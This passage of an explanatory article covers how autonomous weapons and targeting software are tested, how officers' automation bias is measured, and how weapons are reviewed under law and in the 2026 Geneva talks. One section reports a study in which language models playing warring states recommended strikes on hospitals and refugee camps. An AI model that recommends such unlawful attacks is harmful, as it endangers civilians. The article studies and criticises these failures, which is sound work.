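| Match score of at least 0.75 | 0.750 | 0.749 | The program rounds the score before comparing it |
| At most five expected deaths | 5.0 | 5.1 | The program drops the decimals |
| Approval lasts ten minutes | 9 min 59 s | 10 min 1 s | The drone's clock differs from the headquarters' clock |
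| Order to divert within 12 seconds of launch | 11.9 s | 12.1 s | The program counts from the approval instead of the launch |
| Nobody in the building | A recent count of zero | No count | The program reads a blank as zero |

Rules that pass their own tests can still fail in combination. Suppose the missile's rules are to carry on if it loses its radio link and to divert if it loses track of the pickup. Somebody has to decide which rule takes priority if both happen in the same second. With 20 possible faults there are 190 pairs, which a team can run through in simulation. There are also 1,140 groups of three, and the team will probably have to choose which of those to test.

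After that, the system has to run with the crew, weather, jamming and type of street expected in use, because a quiet test range reproduces few of the wartime conditions that can cause failures. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) gives several reasons why autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime, including hacking, false signals, enemy deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapons.

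Once the force is using the system, the reviewer compares the logged estimates with what investigators later find. The log should include the sensor data, the software version, the limit that applied and the name of whoever approved the strike. It should also include refused strikes, because without them nobody can tell whether a strict rule is stopping bad attacks or good ones. The force should decide before the first strike what result would suspend the rule set, such as 50% more deaths than estimated over 50 strikes, because agreeing on this will be much harder in the middle of a campaign.

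### What a clean test record shows

Suppose testers run n independent trials and see no wrongful attack. If the true rate of wrongful attacks is r, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − r)^n

If a system's true failure rate is 1%, it has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent trials without a failure. Testers who see no failures in 300 trials would therefore claim only 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

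Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives roughly 3 / r, which statisticians call the rule of three. If one wrongful attack occurs in testing, the number of trials needed rises by more than half.

| Rate to rule out | Trials with no wrongful attack | Trials with one wrongful attack | Time for a clean record at 20 trials a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | about 470 | 15 days |
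| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | about 4,700 | 5 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | about 47,000 | 4 years |

A rate of 1% is not low. A force that makes 1,000 attacks at that rate will make about ten wrongful ones.

The calculation also holds only if the trials resemble the attacks. If 290 of the 300 trials take place on an open road and ten on a shopping street, with no failures, testers can conclude only that the failure rate on the shopping street is below about 26%. Repeating the same scene adds little. If testers run 30 trials on each of ten streets, and success depends mainly on the street, the evidence is closer to that from ten trials than from 300.

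A simulator can run 30,000 trials overnight, so it is very useful for finding faults. But it contains only what its designers thought of, which makes it much less useful for showing that faults are rare. Suppose 2% of real attacks involve something the simulator leaves out, such as a family living in a parked lorry, and the weapon gets half of those attacks wrong. At least 1% of its real attacks would then be wrongful, and a million simulated trials without a fault would not reveal this.

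Test results also go out of date. If a force runs 20 real trials a day but updates the software every month, each version gets about 600 trials, which can at best support a rate below 0.5%. Even if the software stays the same, an enemy who starts parking launchers under market awnings can make the old trials unrepresentative in a day.

One sensible response is to limit how often a force uses a weapon with a short record. If 300 clean trials support a rate of wrongful attacks below 1%, and the commander may make only five attacks before the next review, the chance of at least one wrongful attack in that period is below about 5%. The limit reduces the damage a hidden fault can do before the review, though it doesn't make the weapon more reliable.

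### Ninety simulated crises

Software that proposes targets needs a different kind of test, because it may recommend an unlawful target even when it has identified the target correctly. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three publicly available language models for unlawful recommendations: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1.

Each simulation began with one fictional country attacking another from the air. A single model played all six countries in the region for 14 turns. On each turn, every country could choose three actions from a menu of 30, which ranged from peace talks to air strikes. Fifteen of the actions were strikes, five each on military targets, "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. After each turn, another program summarised what had happened. Drinkall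 ran the simulation 30 times with each model, ten times each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

| | LLaMA 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | 66.7% | about a third | 16.7% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.4 | 16.8 | 14.8 |
| Average casualty score, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
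| Average casualty score, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

Across the three models, the average casualty score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The choice of model mattered much more than the region. However, Gemini's 16.7% rate comes from only five of 30 simulations and is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 35%. The results for GPT-4o and Gemini were too close for the experiment to distinguish between them.

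Civilian strikes also look rarer as a share of all choices than as a share of simulations. Six countries each make three choices a turn for 14 turns, or 252 choices per simulation. LLaMA's 3.47 civilian strikes are about 1.4% of those choices, and Gemini's 0.90 are about 0.4%. These shares are small, but an adviser that recommended bombing a hospital or a refugee camp once in every 70 suggestions would still be alarming.

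The casualty scores are cruder than they look. For each type of target, Drinkall searched a database of armed violence for attacks between 2015 and 2024 and averaged the civilian deaths from the three deadliest that clearly fitted. The hospital score of 210 is the average of 60, 100 and 471, so a single event accounts for most of it. Drinkall's list dates that event to 2015, but the number matches the toll that Gaza's health ministry gave for the explosion at al-Ahli hospital in October 2023. Both the toll and the cause of that explosion are disputed. Refugee camps score 86 in one of the paper's tables and 64 in another.

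Every strike on a given type of target gets the same score, whatever the turn, so the average rises only when models choose deadlier types of target. If they had attacked only bridges, which score 5, and hospitals, a rise from 16.5 to 27.7 would mean that the share of strikes that hit hospitals had grown from 6% to 11%. The average also leaves out strikes on military targets, so it doesn't measure the total harm in a simulation.

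Drinkall does not present the scores as predictions, and acknowledges that filling half the menu with strikes may have encouraged aggression. The experiment included no human officers for comparison and did not test the software that armed forces use, which may have extra training, a narrower menu and an officer who approves each target. The models also did not have to work out whether a target was civilian. They sometimes chose the strike on a religious gathering even though the menu described it as "causing civilian casualties". This failure differs from the one in Minab, where the file listed a school as a military site.

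A rule like the ethical governor's ban on protected sites would have blocked every strike on a civilian target in the experiment, but none of the 15 to 17 strikes on dual-use targets per simulation. Each of those requires a judgement about civilian harm and military advantage.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with models released in 2026. *ARMOR 2025* can't replace one, because a model could answer its questions about military law correctly and still choose the hospital as a target on turn 12 of a simulated war. A force that wants to know how its own system behaves would have to run simulations like Drinkall's on that system, with its real instructions and menu of options, and put some officers through the same crises.

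### Whether an officer would catch the mistake

Armed forces often answer worries about such results by pointing out that a person approves every strike. Human approval needs testing as much as the software does, because people tend to accept what a machine recommends, a habit called automation bias.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. Students also followed the aid's wrong advice when other instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted it.

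In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues staged a fire alarm with artificial smoke. A robot pointed people towards an unfamiliar exit instead of the door they had entered through. All 26 participants followed it, although half had watched the same robot get lost a few minutes earlier.

None of these people was approving a strike. Officers may be more careful with lives at stake, but they may also be more tired and hurried than students in a laboratory. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Horowitz and Kahn, comes somewhat closer to the military task. It asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, using advice that some participants believed came from AI. People with no experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew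 more. This suggests that a short course could be worse than none, though the participants were members of the public.

Checking targets also takes time. American forces hit about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. Checking each one for ten minutes would have taken about 167 hours, or 21 officers working eight-hour shifts. At the 20 seconds each that one Israeli officer described for Lavender's targets, one officer could approve all of them in under six hours. Dividing the planned number of strikes by the number of people on shift can therefore help a reviewer judge how thorough the checks can be.

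Ten minutes are little use if the screen shows only the program's conclusion. To disagree, an officer needs the original image and its date, the evidence against the identification, and how often similar identifications in that district turned out to be wrong. For the pickup, the officer would need to know that the drone lost sight of it for ninety seconds behind the warehouses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), US Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon's interface to be "readily understandable to trained operators". That requirement is weaker, because a screen showing only a green light marked "lawful" could meet it.

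A force can measure whether its officers catch errors. If the software is wrong about 10% of its targets and officers reject 1%, they are catching at most one error in ten. In exercises, the reviewer can also plant targets that are known to be wrong. Suppose officers approve 12 out of 20 planted errors, so they catch 40%. If 50 of 1,000 real proposals are wrong, about 30 of them would get through. (The real figure would probably be higher, since officers in an exercise may expect a trick.)

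Monitoring an attack that software has started is harder than approving one, because the officer has to notice any mistake and stop the attack before it lands. NDTV reports that the American doctrine revised in April 2026 suggests the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

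### What binds a reviewer now

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't prescribe a method or a number of trials, and states don't have to publish the result. Two governments could review the same drone and reach opposite conclusions, and both would have met the obligation to review it.

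The ICRC reads the duty as requiring a weapon to be understandable, predictable and explainable enough for the reviewer to anticipate how it will behave in its expected use. In its view, a change that affects how the weapon selects or attacks targets requires a new review, even if the change comes from the weapon's own machine learning. It also holds that every strike the weapon might make must be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active, because the person who activates it doesn't choose the particular target.

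The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but Pentagon policy still requires legal reviews. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of hardware and software, including against an enemy who takes countermeasures. It also requires training that makes the weapon's limits clear to operators and commanders.

These requirements may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that the June 2026 memorandum ordered an update of the directive and a review every year after that. The memorandum's stated aims include eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter published by his office, Senator Ruben Gallego warned the Pentagon against shortening tests or reducing safeguards in the new version.

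A Pentagon memorandum of 28 September requires lawyers to finish their reviews of weapons that shoot down drones within ten days of receiving the required information (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that the Pentagon issued a corrected version in November, so reviewers should work from that text.

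Ten days may be enough to read a good file, and the period starts only when the file is complete, so a lawyer can still insist on seeing the test results first. The incentives are more worrying, because anyone who rejects a request under the memorandum must sign an explanation and send it to a task force, which makes refusing more work than approving. Requiring a signed explanation for approvals as well would be fairer to reviewers who have doubts.

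Pentagon software rules that took effect on 8 September help reviewers trace AI-generated changes to code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that developers must record the AI models they used to generate or test code, and that a person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. If a coding assistant changed the minimum match score from 0.75 to 0.7, a reviewer should be able to find out who approved the change.

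Software that only proposes targets largely falls outside this system. Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, and the ICRC excluded decision-support tools from its 2025 position. CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should expand to cover the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. This would be a considerable change for software such as Maven, and probably a good one, because an error in a target list can kill as many people as an error by a drone.

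### The talks in Geneva

The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict and those that target people. It would restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as warships and radars, and to places without civilians. It would also limit how long and over what area a weapon could operate, and how many times it could attack. Users would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off where feasible.

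A drone circling the district in search of grey pickups would fail nearly all of these tests. A gun that shot down mortar rounds at the base would pass most of them, although the town next to the base is a problem. A reviewer could easily check limits on area, hours and number of attacks. The ban on unpredictable weapons would be harder to check, because the ICRC asks for "a reasonable degree of certainty" about a weapon's effects, and nobody has settled whether 300 trials without a failure provide it.

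States have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a binding instrument.

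The proposal failed. Early on 21 November, the conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", according to the Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, carried by WFTV.

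About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to a Reuters account in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays The Guardian, reports that diplomats described Russia as deliberately obstructive and the Americans as looking for a compromise. China, Iran and Ukraine were among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. The same report lists Britain, France, Germany and Turkey as opponents of a binding law but also describes European and NATO states in general as supportive or open, so it leaves their position unclear. In October, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, which is easier to support if the instrument might not be binding.

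Opponents of a new treaty argue that existing humanitarian law is enough. That law already forbids attacking farmers in a pickup, whether a person or a machine selects them. The ICRC replies that states disagree about what the law requires of these weapons, and that a treaty would settle some of those disagreements. Article 36 reviews support the ICRC's argument, since each state conducts its own and few outsiders see them.

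The ICRC also argues for acting early, because the most successful bans, such as the one on blinding lasers, came before anyone had used the weapon in war. That comparison weakens as armies start to use autonomous drones. Landmines may be a closer parallel. Most states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and the number of victims fell greatly, but some military powers never joined the ban.

The parties to the 1980 convention decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as states did for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. A treaty negotiated that way would probably go further than anything Russia or the United States would accept in Geneva, but it would bind only the states that joined it.
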